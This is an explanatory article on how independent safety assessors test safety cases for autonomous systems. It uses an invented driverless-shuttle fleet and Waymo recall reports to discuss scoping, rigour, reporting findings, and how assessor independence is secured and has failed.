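# Independent safety assessment of autonomous systems: how an assessor tests a safety argument

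## What an independent safety assessor does and why autonomous systems are hard to assess

An independent safety assessor judges whether the people who design, build or run a system have shown it to be safe. The assessor is a person or team separate from those people. The role took shape in British defence and rail projects. It now matters to developers of driverless vehicles, ships and drones, who increasingly write down why their systems are safe enough to use and then need someone else to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

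The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), guidance from a joint group of British professional bodies, asks the assessor to judge both whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system satisfies them. The first question is easy to overlook. A vehicle can pass every test its developer set and still be dangerous if no requirement covers, for example, children on scooters.

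### The safety case, and a small example

Most of the assessor's material comes in a safety case, which is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The ISA Working Group, in its *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), asks that the safety case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The use and environment matter because a humanoid robot in a retirement home may be physically the same machine as one in a factory, but the hazards and the measures against them differ (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, *The Safety of Autonomy*, 2024), so nobody can show that such a robot is safe in general.

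In a safety case, a claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence includes test results, calculations and operating records. The safety argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claims. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, covers such trees in its guidance to inspectors, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies the same framework to an AI company's safety case.

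In an invented example, a town runs 20 driverless shuttles that never exceed 30 km/h. Each shuttle drives 150 km every day, so the fleet covers 3,000 km a day and about 1.1 million km a year. Two remote assistants are on duty to advise the shuttles from a distance. An assistant can tell a stopped shuttle that it may pass a parked van, but cannot steer or brake it. If three shuttles ask for help at the same moment, one of them has to wait.

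The operator's main claim is that this service is safe enough to carry passengers on its town routes. Froome (2005), in *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, gives a typical top-level argument with four supporting claims. Adapted to the shuttles, it might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence the operator might offer |
|---|---|
| The safety requirements capture what "safe" has to mean on these streets. | An analysis of the hazards on each route; the level of risk the town accepts |
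| The shuttles and the two remote assistants meet those requirements. | Track tests, simulation, trial mileage, records of how fast the assistants answered |
| The service will stay safe as software, vehicles and staff change. | Update procedures, maintenance and training records, incident reports |
| The assumptions behind the safety case hold in this town. | Surveys of traffic, weather, road layout and roadworks |

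Suppose the operator reports that the shuttles always stopped for a dummy pedestrian on a test track. This result supports a claim about the town only if the track resembles the town's streets, the dummy resembles the people who walk there, and the software tested is the software now in service. If the track had dry asphalt and the main shopping street has wet cobbles, the claim lacks support even if the test was faultless.

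Froome observes that many safety cases leave their argument implicit, so the assessor has to reconstruct it before testing it. The assumptions in the table's last row are the ones most often left unstated, since they include the whole operating domain: the roads, weather, speeds, traffic and other conditions in which the system should work. An engineer who has spent two years on the project may no longer notice that "the shuttle can detect the kerb" assumes there is no snow.

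### What sets assessment apart from its neighbours

The shuttle case involves four parties. The developer designs the vehicles and their driving software. The company that runs the service is the duty holder, the organisation that remains responsible for the system's safety. In other projects the developer and the duty holder are the same firm. The assessor gives an opinion on the safety case. The regulator is a public authority with legal power to permit, restrict or stop the service.

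An independent safety assessor judges whether the developer and the duty holder have shown the system to be safe, and may use audit, document review and new analysis to do so. People outside the field often call this work an audit, but an audit checks that people followed the process they said they would follow. If the operator's procedure requires engineers to rerun a set of simulated scenarios before every software release, an auditor looks for the records of those runs. An assessor also examines whether the scenarios include a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus, and whether the simulated bus blocks the simulated sensors as a real one would.

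Froome insists on the wider job because safety is fundamentally a property of the equipment, not of the process that produced it, and a team can follow a poor process perfectly. Froome also describes how a narrow reading of the job leads to disputes. A contractor may refuse to hand over the data behind its failure rates, arguing that analysing data is not part of an audit. In Froome's view, the contractor has no right to refuse if the assessor judges the data essential to the safety argument.

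Advice is harder to separate from assessment. An assessor who rewrites a weak chapter of the safety case would later be assessing their own work. Ministry of Defence guidelines quoted by the ISA Working Group warn that assessors who advise "then have an interest in the success of the advice", and recommend hiring separate consultants. Froome is a little less strict. He remarks that an assessor who calls something unacceptable without saying why is not much help, and that general advice about how safety arguments work can be acceptable when it is not specific to the project. That test seems workable for a railway signal but probably less so for a driverless shuttle, where so little general practice exists that almost any useful advice will be specific.

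Certification means that a body attests conformity to a published standard. ERA, the European Union's railway agency, reproduces definitions from the quality-management standard ISO 9000 that include certifying organisations among those that carry out third-party audits. A certificate is only as informative as the standard behind it. McDermid and colleagues find that the standards for autonomous systems mostly set goals, and that the general frameworks tend to lack objective criteria for checking compliance.

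Regulation differs from all of these because a regulator can compel compliance. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, from the state's freeways, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). No assessor could have imposed that ban. In the defence arrangement that Froome describes, the assessor has no veto, and the duty holder may overrule a recommendation but keeps full responsibility for what happens next. Elsewhere, the force of an assessor's finding depends on the legal regime.

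### Where the role came from

The requirement for an independent safety assessor on British defence projects first appeared in Interim Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence published in 1991. The consultancy Adelard wrote it, with Froome and Robin Bloomfield as principal authors, so Froome's history of the role is an insider's account. They drew on their experience in the health and safety department of the Central Electricity Generating Board, where they worked during the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The department scrutinised safety independently of the people who ran the power stations, up to board level, and dealt with the nuclear inspectorate. Defence had no statutory regulator at the time, so Froome and Bloomfield gave the new role some of a regulator's duties as well as the independent scrutiny.

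Their draft called this person the "independent safety assessor", but late in the drafting the steering committee changed the title to "independent safety auditor". Froome blames that change for confusion ever since over the scope of the job, and the evidence supports him. Issue 4 of the standard, as reproduced by the IET, a British engineering institution, kept the title of auditor but assigned the auditor "audits and other assessment activities". The ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) has a footnote explaining that the A in "ISA" can stand for assessor, auditor, advisor, assessment or assurance. Part 1 of the standard, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, has reached its eighth issue.

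Who appoints the assessor also changed. In 1991 the ministry had Crown Immunity, a legal protection for government bodies, and largely left safety to its contractors, so the drafters expected the contractor to appoint the auditor. Once the immunity had gone, the leader of the ministry's project team normally became the duty holder who seeks the assessor's opinion. How independent the assessor must be from whoever pays is a matter of degree, and standards define several levels.

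### What autonomy changes

Removing the driver does not by itself make a system hard to assess. London's Docklands Light Railway runs trains automatically, and McDermid and colleagues credit railways of this kind with good safety records. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks, and a signalling system controls where the trains go. The shuttles have neither, and they share the street with cyclists, delivery vans and dogs.

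On an ordinary bus, the driver deals with whatever the designers failed to imagine. The safety case seldom has to mention this because everyone takes it for granted. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) states that with an autonomous system, "we can no longer rely on a suitably qualified human" to respond safely to the unusual. McDermid and colleagues regard this transfer of decisions from humans to machines as the most fundamental challenge. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in thousands of details that nobody specified, and a machine has to make the same decisions without a human understanding of the world. The assessor of the shuttles therefore has to look for things that no requirement mentions because no bus operator needed to write them down.

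Many of those decisions now come from machine learning, where developers train software on examples instead of writing rules for it. An assessor can compare conventional software with its specification, but a learned pedestrian detector has no full specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and the program is a mass of numbers. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Really Different with AI?* that such models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, and that a slight change in input can significantly change the output. They also discuss the safety researcher Koopman's argument that rigorous engineering traditionally gives people good grounds to expect a system to be safe before testing starts, and that tests then confirm or refute this expectation. Machine learning weakens those grounds, so the safety argument must rely more on test results than it used to.

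Nolte and colleagues attribute only part of the difficulty to machine learning. Developers cannot foresee every situation that a vehicle will meet on a public road, even if they write every line of the software by hand. This distinction helps an assessor locate the weak point behind failures that would look much the same in an incident log. If a shuttle fails because nobody foresaw a carnival procession, the weak point is the analysis of the town, whereas a detector that misses people in yellow raincoats more likely has a problem in its training data.

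Waymo's robotaxis have met several unforeseen situations. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported a recall after some drove past ramp-closure signs into those zones. Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026, one again concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly obstructed the officer. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes another incident, on a Californian freeway, where a robotaxi tried to drive past a patrol car that was weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan had not known of the manoeuvre either on first encountering it, but slowed down.

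None of this shows that the cars are worse than human drivers. Waymo says they do better than comparable human benchmarks and cause far fewer injuries. But a fleet can have a good average and still behave badly in one kind of situation, so an assessor has to look at both. The cars also keep meeting new situations as they gain experience, at least while a service is expanding. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the company's spread to 15 US cities with a continuing run of events that the cars are not prepared for.

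The software can also change after it has been assessed. Late in 2025 Waymo sent out an update meant to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy, and the federal road-safety regulator is now asking whether the update failed. The timing alone does not settle that, since a growing fleet also meets more school buses, but it does show why an assessor cannot treat a fix as proof that the fault has gone. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) gives two reasons why updates are hard to judge. Testers cannot cover all the conditions, and they often cannot tell whether a change in behaviour is an improvement, because nobody has an exact definition of correct driving. If a new release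 makes the shuttles brake earlier for people near the kerb, for example, pedestrians are safer, but a standing passenger may fall. If the operator installs that release overnight, all 20 vehicles will be running it by morning, and the assessor's opinion will apply only to the old version.

Assessors also have few earlier systems to compare a new one with. The ISA Working Group lists novel technology, complexity and developers' inexperience with similar systems among the factors that make errors in a safety case more likely, though long experience can lead to complacency. McDermid and colleagues offer a systematic method for building safety cases for autonomous systems, but concede that it does not specify precisely how much evidence is enough. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of specialists, conclude that the assurance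 of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". An assessor can still reach a defensible judgement, but has to justify more of it from first principles.

Finally, the shuttles' safety depends on a socio-technical arrangement, a combination of machines, people, procedures and organisations. It includes the two remote assistants, the technicians who clean and align the sensors, and the town's police and fire crews. The emergency services complicate the assessment because they do not work for the duty holder and may never have agreed to the role. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who fell asleep on a late-night ride and woke to firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. A bus driver could have checked on him in person. If the shuttle operator plans to call the fire brigade for an unresponsive passenger,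 the safety case depends on how quickly the brigade arrives, and the assessor has to check whether the brigade has been told about the plan.

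## How an assessment is planned, carried out and reported

An assessor's work begins with a contract. The client, usually the duty holder, agrees terms of reference with the assessor that settle what the assessor will judge and what material the assessor may see. In its procurement guidance, the ISA Working Group asks clients to identify the system, the setting it will operate in and anything the assessment will leave out.

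Exclusions from the scope of an assessment need care. If the shuttle operator's terms cover only "the vehicles", the assessor has no remit to examine the control room where the two remote assistants sit, or the mobile network that connects them to the fleet. A competent assessor could then miss the problem of three shuttles calling at once. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012), a set of ten requirements on matters from competence to escalation, defines a system to include procedures and people as well as hardware and software. Under the code, assessors should also report safety problems they notice outside their remit, but they are unlikely to notice many in a control room they haven't visited.

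Assessors can have trouble getting access to evidence too, because much of the evidence about a shuttle belongs to its developer or the developer's suppliers. The firm that makes the laser scanners, for example, may treat its failure data as a trade secret. For British defence contracts, the Safety Management Offices Group's *Guidance for Integrated Project Teams* (2004) provides a standard clause that requires the contractor to open its own and its subcontractors' records to the assessor. The ISA Working Group wants clients to declare any restrictions on access before they hire an assessor. An assessor who discovers a restriction halfway through may have to choose between delaying the assessment and giving an opinion based on incomplete evidence.

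The assessor then has to learn how the system works, where it will operate and what could go wrong. The ISA Working Group says this must happen before planning, and suggests that the client start by explaining what it sees as the key points of the safety case. On the shuttle project, the assessor would probably learn more from a few days of riding the routes and a shift beside the remote assistants than from the first hundred pages of documentation.

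### Setting the rigour

Rigour means how much of the argument the assessor examines, how deeply, and by what methods. More rigour makes finding an error more likely but takes more effort, so the assessor has to decide where to apply it. The ISA Working Group bases this decision on how likely the safety case is to contain errors that matter for safety and on the greatest harm the system could do. Rigour should increase as either increases.

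Novelty, complexity, weak safety management and a developer's history of weak safety cases all raise the likelihood of errors. So do reused components, because the project team may not fully understand how they behave. A strong and mature legal regime lowers the likelihood.

To judge the greatest harm, the assessor looks at past accidents with similar systems, how severe an accident could be, and whether protection is active or passive. Passive protection, such as a railing between the pavement and the road, works without anyone or anything having to act. The shuttles depend almost entirely on active protection such as emergency braking, which fails if the sensors, software or brakes fail when it is needed.

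The risk claimed in the safety case cannot determine how rigorous the assessment should be, because that claim is a product of the argument under assessment. Suppose the operator concludes that the shuttles will seriously injure someone once in 10 million km, which for this fleet means about once in nine years. On that figure, a light review looks reasonable. But if the operator has made a mistake and the true rate is a hundred times higher, the fleet will seriously injure someone about every five weeks, and a light review is the kind least likely to find the mistake.

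The ISA Working Group gives this warning in a footnote, and the older defence guidance shows why it is needed. That guidance, from the Safety Management Offices Group, lets a project use a single, less experienced assessor for a low-risk system, partly because an unsafe system is unlikely to reach service "because of the amount of mitigation". But the assessor has to find out whether the mitigation works. The newer guidance still has some of this problem, since its factors for judging the greatest harm include the developer's outline safety argument. An assessor can reduce this dependence by asking what a shuttle could do to someone if each protective measure failed, which can be answered with very little trust in the developer's figures.

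Coverage is the share of the argument that the assessor examines. The ISA Working Group recommends full coverage for complex, novel or high-risk systems. For low-risk systems and modest variants of established ones, the assessor can examine a sample, chosen either at random or from the hazards with the worst consequences.

Depth is how far the assessor follows a claim towards the raw evidence. Industry reliability data may be enough for a bought-in component that will work in benign conditions. If the component will face extreme heat or vibration, the assessor may want evidence of how it performs in those conditions. A safety case that stops short of the necessary depth has a weakness, and the assessor should not make the assessment shallower to match.

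The choice of method matters as much as coverage and depth. The first three columns below follow the ISA Working Group's planning guidance, and the last column applies the stronger method to the shuttles.

| What the assessor examines | Weaker method | Stronger method | Stronger method on the shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Check that they seem credible | Analyse whether they are complete and correct | Write out every step from "stopped on the track" to "safe in this town" and look for missing ones |
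| Tests | Judge whether the results look plausible | Examine the tests' relevance, coverage, method, conduct and results | Compare the dummy, road surface and software version with those in the real service |
| Calculations | Judge whether the answer looks plausible | Repeat the calculation, try another method, vary the inputs | Recalculate the stopping distance for wet cobbles |
| Hazards | Look through the list informally | Analyse systematically whether the list is complete and correct | Go along each route and ask at every junction and stop what could go wrong |

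A stopping-distance calculation shows what an assessor can learn by varying the inputs. A vehicle that travels at speed v, reacts after time t and then slows at a constant rate a stops in a distance of vt + v²/(2a). At 30 km/h, v is 8.3 metres per second. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops in about 11 metres. An assessor who only checks for plausibility will accept that answer, which is correct for a dry road. If wet cobbles reduce the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the distance grows to nearly 16 metres, and the shuttle can no longer stop in time for a pedestrian 13 metres away.

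The assessor can apply more rigour to some parts of the safety case than to others. On the shuttles, pedestrian detection and emergency braking should get the most. The detector uses machine learning and has no full specification, so errors in this part of the safety case are likely, and a failure could kill someone. The assessor would examine every hazard that involves people in the road, trace each safeguard to the original test records, watch some of the tests and repeat the important calculations.

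The assessor can give the folding seats in the cabin much less scrutiny. If their supplier has sold the same model to bus companies for years, and the worst likely outcome is a pinched finger or a bruise, the assessor could read the supplier's reliability data, check that a few of the listed hazards have plausible safeguards, and move on.

That decision is provisional, and the ISA Working Group asks assessors to allow for revising it in the plan. For example, the assessor might learn from the design documents that the driving software uses seat sensors to check whether everyone is sitting down, and brakes more gently if someone is standing. A faulty sensor could then lengthen the stopping distance in front of a child. The assessor would need to examine the sensors as closely as the brakes, but could leave the seat cushions in the low-rigour group.

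### Writing the plan and choosing the team

According to the Safety Management Offices Group, the plan should cover the scope, the strategy, staff competence, any special issues and a programme of work tied to the project's milestones. The ISA Working Group adds details that inexperienced planners may forget, such as holidays, spare time for delays and firm deadlines for the client to hand over documents.

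Most of these details are there because assessors often work against a deadline. They may receive the finished safety case shortly before launch, when the developer has very little time to act on a serious finding. Reviewing drafts lets the assessor warn the client early, but the formal opinion applies only to the final version. The plan for the shuttles should therefore state which software release the safety case covers and what the assessor will do if the developer replaces that release a week before launch. The ISA Working Group accepts that some delay may be unavoidable because the assessor has to put safety first.

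Clients may also want to limit an assessment to save money. The Safety Management Offices Group calls a lack of resources a poor reason to do so, and says that correcting a deficiency after an inadequate assessment costs significantly more than the client saved. This is plausible, but the group gives no figures, and it wrote the guide with help from Adelard, which sells such assessments.

The assessor must also explain in writing why they are competent to assess this particular system. One person seldom knows enough to assess a complex system. Froome prefers teams for most projects because the members can review one another's work and bring in specialists, for example in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Under the ISA Working Group's Code, one person still takes overall responsibility, typically someone with the British professional qualification of Chartered Engineer.

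The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) divides competence into technical skills, behaviour, and knowledge of the field and its laws. Its three levels are supervised practitioner, who works under someone else's direction; practitioner, who works alone; and expert, who knows how systems have failed in the past and can handle novel situations. A driverless town service surely needs at least one such expert, but so few of these services exist that it is not obvious where that person would have gained the experience.

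According to the framework, clients do not usually specify behavioural skills when they hire an assessor. That seems a mistake, because Froome describes the job as stressful, especially on a troubled project that is short of time and money. He wants assessors who can defend a position firmly without being confrontational.

The framework's examples of technical knowledge include railway signalling and embedded real-time software, but not machine learning or simulation. International rules give some idea of what it would need to add, since an assessor has to be able to judge the work they cover. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for these rules, which requires a manufacturer to run a safety management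 system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after deployment. It also summarises draft guidance on the credibility of simulations and the interaction between vehicles and their users.

The shuttle team might therefore consist of a lead assessor from the bus or rail industry, a machine-learning specialist, someone who can compare a simulator with reality, and a human-factors specialist for the remote assistants. At least one of them should know enough statistics to interpret incident records. The ISA Working Group points out that whoever judges an assessor's competence must be competent to do so. A town bus company may therefore need its own adviser to check that candidates have the expertise they claim.

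### Examining the argument

Froome organises the scrutiny around the four supporting claims of the typical top-level argument. The assessor judges whether the case for each claim is complete and correct. Froome examines in detail the first claim, that the safety requirements capture what "safe" has to mean, and identifies four things to check.

The assessor first reviews the contract, checking whether its safety requirements are correct, complete, consistent and achievable, and whether they conform to the law and the relevant standards. The contract should also secure the evidence that later parts of the argument will need. If it does not require the developer to hand over recordings of emergency stops, for example, the shuttle operator may find a year later that it cannot show how often its vehicles brake for no reason.

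The assessor next examines the hazard analysis that produced the requirements. This involves checking the analysis itself, reviewing the reports, auditing the process and attending some of the meetings. Attending is worthwhile because minutes usually list the hazards the group accepted, but may omit any that somebody raised and the chair dismissed.

The assessor then compares the project's safety criteria, meaning the level of risk it treats as acceptable, with official guidance and the criteria of similar projects. For the shuttles, the natural comparison is with ordinary buses, but "as safe as a bus" could refer to injuries per kilometre driven or per passenger carried. A small shuttle that injures people as often per kilometre as a full-sized bus would do worse per passenger, because it carries fewer people. The assessor has to find out which measure the operator used and why.

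The description of the system and its operating environment must be detailed enough for a reader to follow the safety argument. If the description leaves out that one route crosses a school entrance, nobody can tell whether the requirements cover that entrance.

Assessors need to do more than read documents to judge the second claim, that the system meets its requirements. Froome expects them to run their own analyses, such as a separate model of how often the hardware or software will fail. They may also follow one hazard from the first analysis through to the finished safeguard, which engineers call a vertical slice. An assessor may watch the test of a high-risk property in person, but the ISA Working Group treats this as only part of the evidence, since a well-run test can have the wrong objectives. In its Code, the group also asks for a balance between direct evidence, such as test results,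 and indirect evidence, such as proof that the team followed a sound process.

An assessment is much harder when the safety case contains plenty of material but no explicit argument. Reviewers then have to do what the *GSN Community Standard* (2018) calls "industrial archaeology". The standard comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, and GSN is a notation for drawing an argument as a tree. To recover the argument, the standard describes marking the claims, assumptions and evidence with coloured highlighters and linking them with cross-references. The reviewer then tries to redraw the whole argument as a tree, which also tests understanding, because a reviewer who cannot draw the argument has probably not understood it.

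Assessors can find some faults at this stage, before judging the quality of the evidence. A claim may have nothing supporting it, a test report may not support any particular claim, or the argument may be circular. The SCSC advises reviewers to consider stopping when they find a serious problem of this kind, since an argument can look weak merely because its author expressed it badly.

The shuttle operator's chapter on remote assistance might describe the consoles, the staff rota and the average response time without stating what these facts should prove. The assessor could reconstruct the missing claim as "an assistant always answers before a waiting shuttle becomes a danger". Writing the claim down makes the gap easy to see, because an average response time does not show what happens when three shuttles call at once. The assessor should then ask the operator whether it meant to make this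 claim, because an assessor who supplies a better claim without asking has started to write the safety case.

### Reporting findings and following them up

The ISA Working Group's Code requires formal communication about safety to be clear, timely, objective and documented, and to separate fact and evidence from opinion and judgement. In the shuttle report, the facts might be that the developer ran every pedestrian braking test on dry asphalt and that the main shopping street has cobbles, which are often wet. The assessor's judgement would be that the tests do not support the claim that the shuttles stop in time on that street. With the two separated, the operator can see that it could either correct the facts by producing a wet-weather test or contest the judgement by explaining why the dry results also apply to wet cobbles.

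The Code also advises assessors to avoid subjectivity in their findings, because nobody can adequately defend a subjective opinion. An assessor's job is to deliver a judgement, so this probably means that every judgement should rest on stated evidence, and the ISA Working Group's planning guidance does ask assessors to justify their conclusions in that way. Findings should also be specific. The SCSC notes that a comment about "lack of coverage" is more useful to an author than a blanket criticism such as "insufficient argument". The report should leave out spelling mistakes and other minor errors unless they change the meaning, as a typo giving the shuttles' top speed as 80 km/h would.

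The main report should reach the client before a major milestone such as the start of trials or entry into service. The Safety Management Offices Group wants it to contain an assessment of the safety argument, a summary of the work, references to the documents examined, a discussion of particular safety issues, and conclusions and recommendations. Urgent concerns should not wait for the main report; an assessor can raise them by telephone and confirm the main points by email. The ISA Working Group lets the client comment on reports before the assessor finalises them, but not veto them or demand changes.

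Sometimes the project team rejects a finding. The ISA Working Group asks clients to identify in advance the managers responsible for safety, up to the company safety director, so that the assessor can take a concern to them without penalty. If those managers also reject it, under the group's Code the assessor should make best endeavours to inform the people or organisations responsible for the system's safety, which may include the safety authority.

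The Safety Management Offices Group set out a form of arbitration for deadlocks on defence projects. The assessor and the opposing party each write a report on the dispute and read the other's. They then write a joint report on exactly where they agree and disagree. A member of a Ministry of Defence safety office chairs a hearing, which usually lasts half a day. Both parties make a final written submission, and the office gives written advice. The joint report is probably the most useful step, because people who have to define their disagreement precisely often find it is smaller than they thought. If the project team still overrules the assessor, it should record a robust justification. A town shuttle service has no such office, so its terms of reference should name an arbiter before any dispute begins.

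Under the ISA Working Group's Code, assessors should also, where appropriate, track issues to a satisfactory resolution. A client's promise to fix an issue does not resolve it. The operator might respond to the finding about the cobbles by limiting the shuttles to 20 km/h on that street whenever it is wet. With the same reaction time and braking as before, this cuts the stopping distance there from nearly 16 metres to about 8, so the remedy is sufficient in theory. The assessor should keep the finding open until there is evidence that the new limit is in the software the fleet runs and that a shuttle can distinguish a wet street from a dry one.

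## How independence is secured and how it has failed

Keeping a finding open can delay a launch, and the people who want the launch usually pay the assessor. The ISA Working Group's Code requires assessors to ensure that nothing might affect their impartiality or call it into question. This is demanding because an assessor can depend on a project through reporting lines, money and career, authorship of part of the work, assumptions shared with the developer, or reliance on the developer for data. Standards deal with reporting lines and authorship much better than with the other dependencies.

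### How an assessor can depend on a project

If the assessor of the shuttles reports to the developer's head of engineering, the person whose work is being assessed decides the assessor's pay and next job. Koopman, in *Independence and Safety*, describes an extreme case in which the head of engineering will get a huge bonus if the assessor signs off on time, and threatens to fire an assessor who refuses and keep them from ever working in the industry again. Koopman concedes in a footnote that a small part of this pressure would be enough in practice. Appealing to more senior managers may not help. If the next round of funding depends on an on-time launch, everyone up to the chief executive has the same reason to want the assessor to sign off.

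An assessor who reports to a separate manager may still have money at stake. Koopman gives the example of someone whom nobody is pressing for an answer, but who holds a few million dollars in stock options that will be worthless if the company fails to deliver on time. Outside consultants have no stock options, but they want more work, and their own employer may press them in order to keep the client. The ISA Working Group tells assessors under such pressure to raise the matter with management, and says they may also ask their professional institution for advice. Froome's informal test is that a searching assessment should improve the assessor's career prospects. The driverless vehicle industry may currently fail that test, because it has few developers and a consultant known for stopping launches could wait a long time for the next contract.

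Froome notes that a client may hesitate to dismiss an ineffective assessor for fear of seeming to interfere with the assessor's independence. Froome proposes that the client monitor how much of the safety argument the assessor has covered, which doesn't require taking a view on the findings.

Assessors also lose independence when they assess their own work, because people have trouble seeing faults in what they made and have some reason not to look for them. The same applies to work by the assessor's firm. Under the Code, assessors should make sure that their organisation's other activities, such as supplying a subsystem within the scope of the assessment, do not compromise them. An assessor from the firm that sold the shuttle developer its simulator is badly placed to judge whether the simulator is realistic, even if the assessor has never met the people who built it.

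Shared assumptions are harder to detect than conflicts of interest because a declaration of interests does not reveal them. If the assessor and the developer's engineers learned their trade at the same two or three companies, they may all assume that a laser scanner will detect a kerb. A team with mixed backgrounds is more likely to notice such an assumption, which is a reason to include someone who has worked on buses or railways, even if they know less about the software.

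Finally, an assessor with none of these ties may still know only what the developer reveals. The developer's engineers decide which test runs count as valid, which recordings to keep and what to call a near miss. Suppose they send the assessor a summary of 400 emergency stops, after removing 30 they attributed to sensor faults. If some of those 30 happened beside a school, the assessor could not tell from the summary. A contractual right to see the records helps only if the assessor suspects that something is missing.

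### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines four levels of independence for people who check safety work. IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes between an independent person, department and organisation. The last column shows who might check the shuttles' pedestrian detector.

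| Standard and level | How separate the checker must be | Possible checker on the shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, I0 and I1 | A different person from the one who created the work | Another engineer in the detector team |
| ISO 26262, I2 | Someone independent of the team | An engineer from the braking team |
| ISO 26262, I3 | Someone independent of the department | A member of the quality department |
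| IEC 61508, person | An independent person | Another engineer who took no part in the work |
| IEC 61508, department | An independent department | The quality department |
| IEC 61508, organisation | An independent organisation | An outside assessment firm |

I0 differs from I1 in that the check is only recommended. More critical systems usually need a higher level of independence. IEC 61508 ties the choice to the safety integrity level, a grade for how dependably a safety function has to work. When Froome wrote in 2005, one set of Ministry of Defence rules called for an assessor from an independent company, or at least one whose management was separate up to board level.

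These levels are useful mainly because anyone with an organisation chart can check them. But a chart shows little about financial interests and nothing about assumptions, and it is less informative in some companies than in others. Koopman objects that the ISO 26262 levels are based on a traditional car company and don't account for plausible failures of senior management. In a start-up of 60 people, the quality department might be two engineers who hold the same share options as everyone else and have lunch with the founder, yet they would satisfy I3.

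UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles from the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories, goes further. Koopman was its lead technical contributor. It requires reviewers to disclose potential conflicts of interest and the basis for their claim to competence. They must have taken no part in the engineering development, and their management must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an external body must also accredit the assessor's independence, and that body must itself be accredited as a competent and independent judge of assessors.

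Under the British Code, by contrast, assessors declare and justify their own independence in writing, and report any conflict that arises later. The external check improves on this because an honest assessor may not recognise a conflict. Koopman also applies the rule on development work to consultants. A firm may help a developer prepare for an assessment or carry out the assessment, but a team that does both loses its independence.

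Despite these rules, UL 4600 allows the assessor to be an employee of the developer. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Koopman encourages companies to use a third party. The company also doesn't have to announce the result. When the assessor signs off, Koopman told the magazine, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Passengers on the shuttles would then be unable to find out whether there had been an assessor or how independent the assessor was.

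### Koopman's definition

Koopman proposes a different test from the ISO levels. Under his test, a safety review is independent if the reviewers are technically competent to do it and have "no substantive incentives to stating a particular outcome", apart from their obligation to use sound professional judgement.

Independence includes competence, because reviewers who cannot follow the work have to take the developer's word for it. Koopman points out that technical experts can easily tell a story that a non-expert will find no fault with. A review board may know a great deal about operations and system safety but only a little about machine learning. On the shuttle project, such a board would probably examine the remote assistants' work very well but believe whatever the developer told it about the pedestrian detector.

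The two approaches can rank candidates differently. Suppose the shuttle developer is choosing between a quality engineer with many stock options and a semi-retired specialist in machine vision. The specialist would work for a fixed fee, owns no shares and wants no further contracts, but would report to the manager of the detector team. The quality engineer ranks higher under ISO 26262's levels, but the specialist ranks higher under Koopman's definition, which most passengers would probably prefer.

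However, the definition is hard to apply. An organization chart doesn't show a person's incentives, and the definition depends heavily on the word "substantive", since anyone who accepts a fee has some reason to keep the client happy. A company could also claim that its employees' professionalism outweighs their bonuses, and an outsider would struggle to disprove this. It seems best to treat the formal levels as a minimum that the developer must demonstrate, and then ask, as Koopman does, what happens to the people who meet it if they say no.

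Koopman also suggests using incentives to support the assessment. If a company cannot launch without a positive result, the pressure on managers to meet the launch date becomes pressure to pass the assessment. The applicable rules determine whether assessors have this veto. A veto also gives managers a stronger motive to pressure the assessor, which makes protecting the assessor more important.

### How much an assessor may advise

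In the wet cobbles example, the operator proposed limiting the shuttles to 20 km/h. If the assessor had proposed the limit, they would have been assessing their own idea.

The Code therefore restricts assessors to general advice that they would give to any broadly similar project. They may describe good practice in safety management, interpret standards and explain the consequences of particular technology choices, but they may not recommend a design option or technology, or propose specific measures against a hazard. The shuttle assessor could not tell the operator to reduce the speed limit to 20 km/h, but could say that any argument based on track tests has to explain why the results apply to the real road surface, and could recommend published guidance on how to do this.

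Froome describes a "classic problem" in which a contractor asks the assessor to revise the parts of the safety documents that the assessor found unsatisfactory. The request is understandable, since the assessor evidently knows what a good version would look like. The assessor should refuse, but may show how to make the revision by referring to standards, guidance or papers, or possibly by analogy with similar projects. Froome expects requests for advice to become more common as standards move from prescribing solutions to setting goals, because goals need more interpretation.

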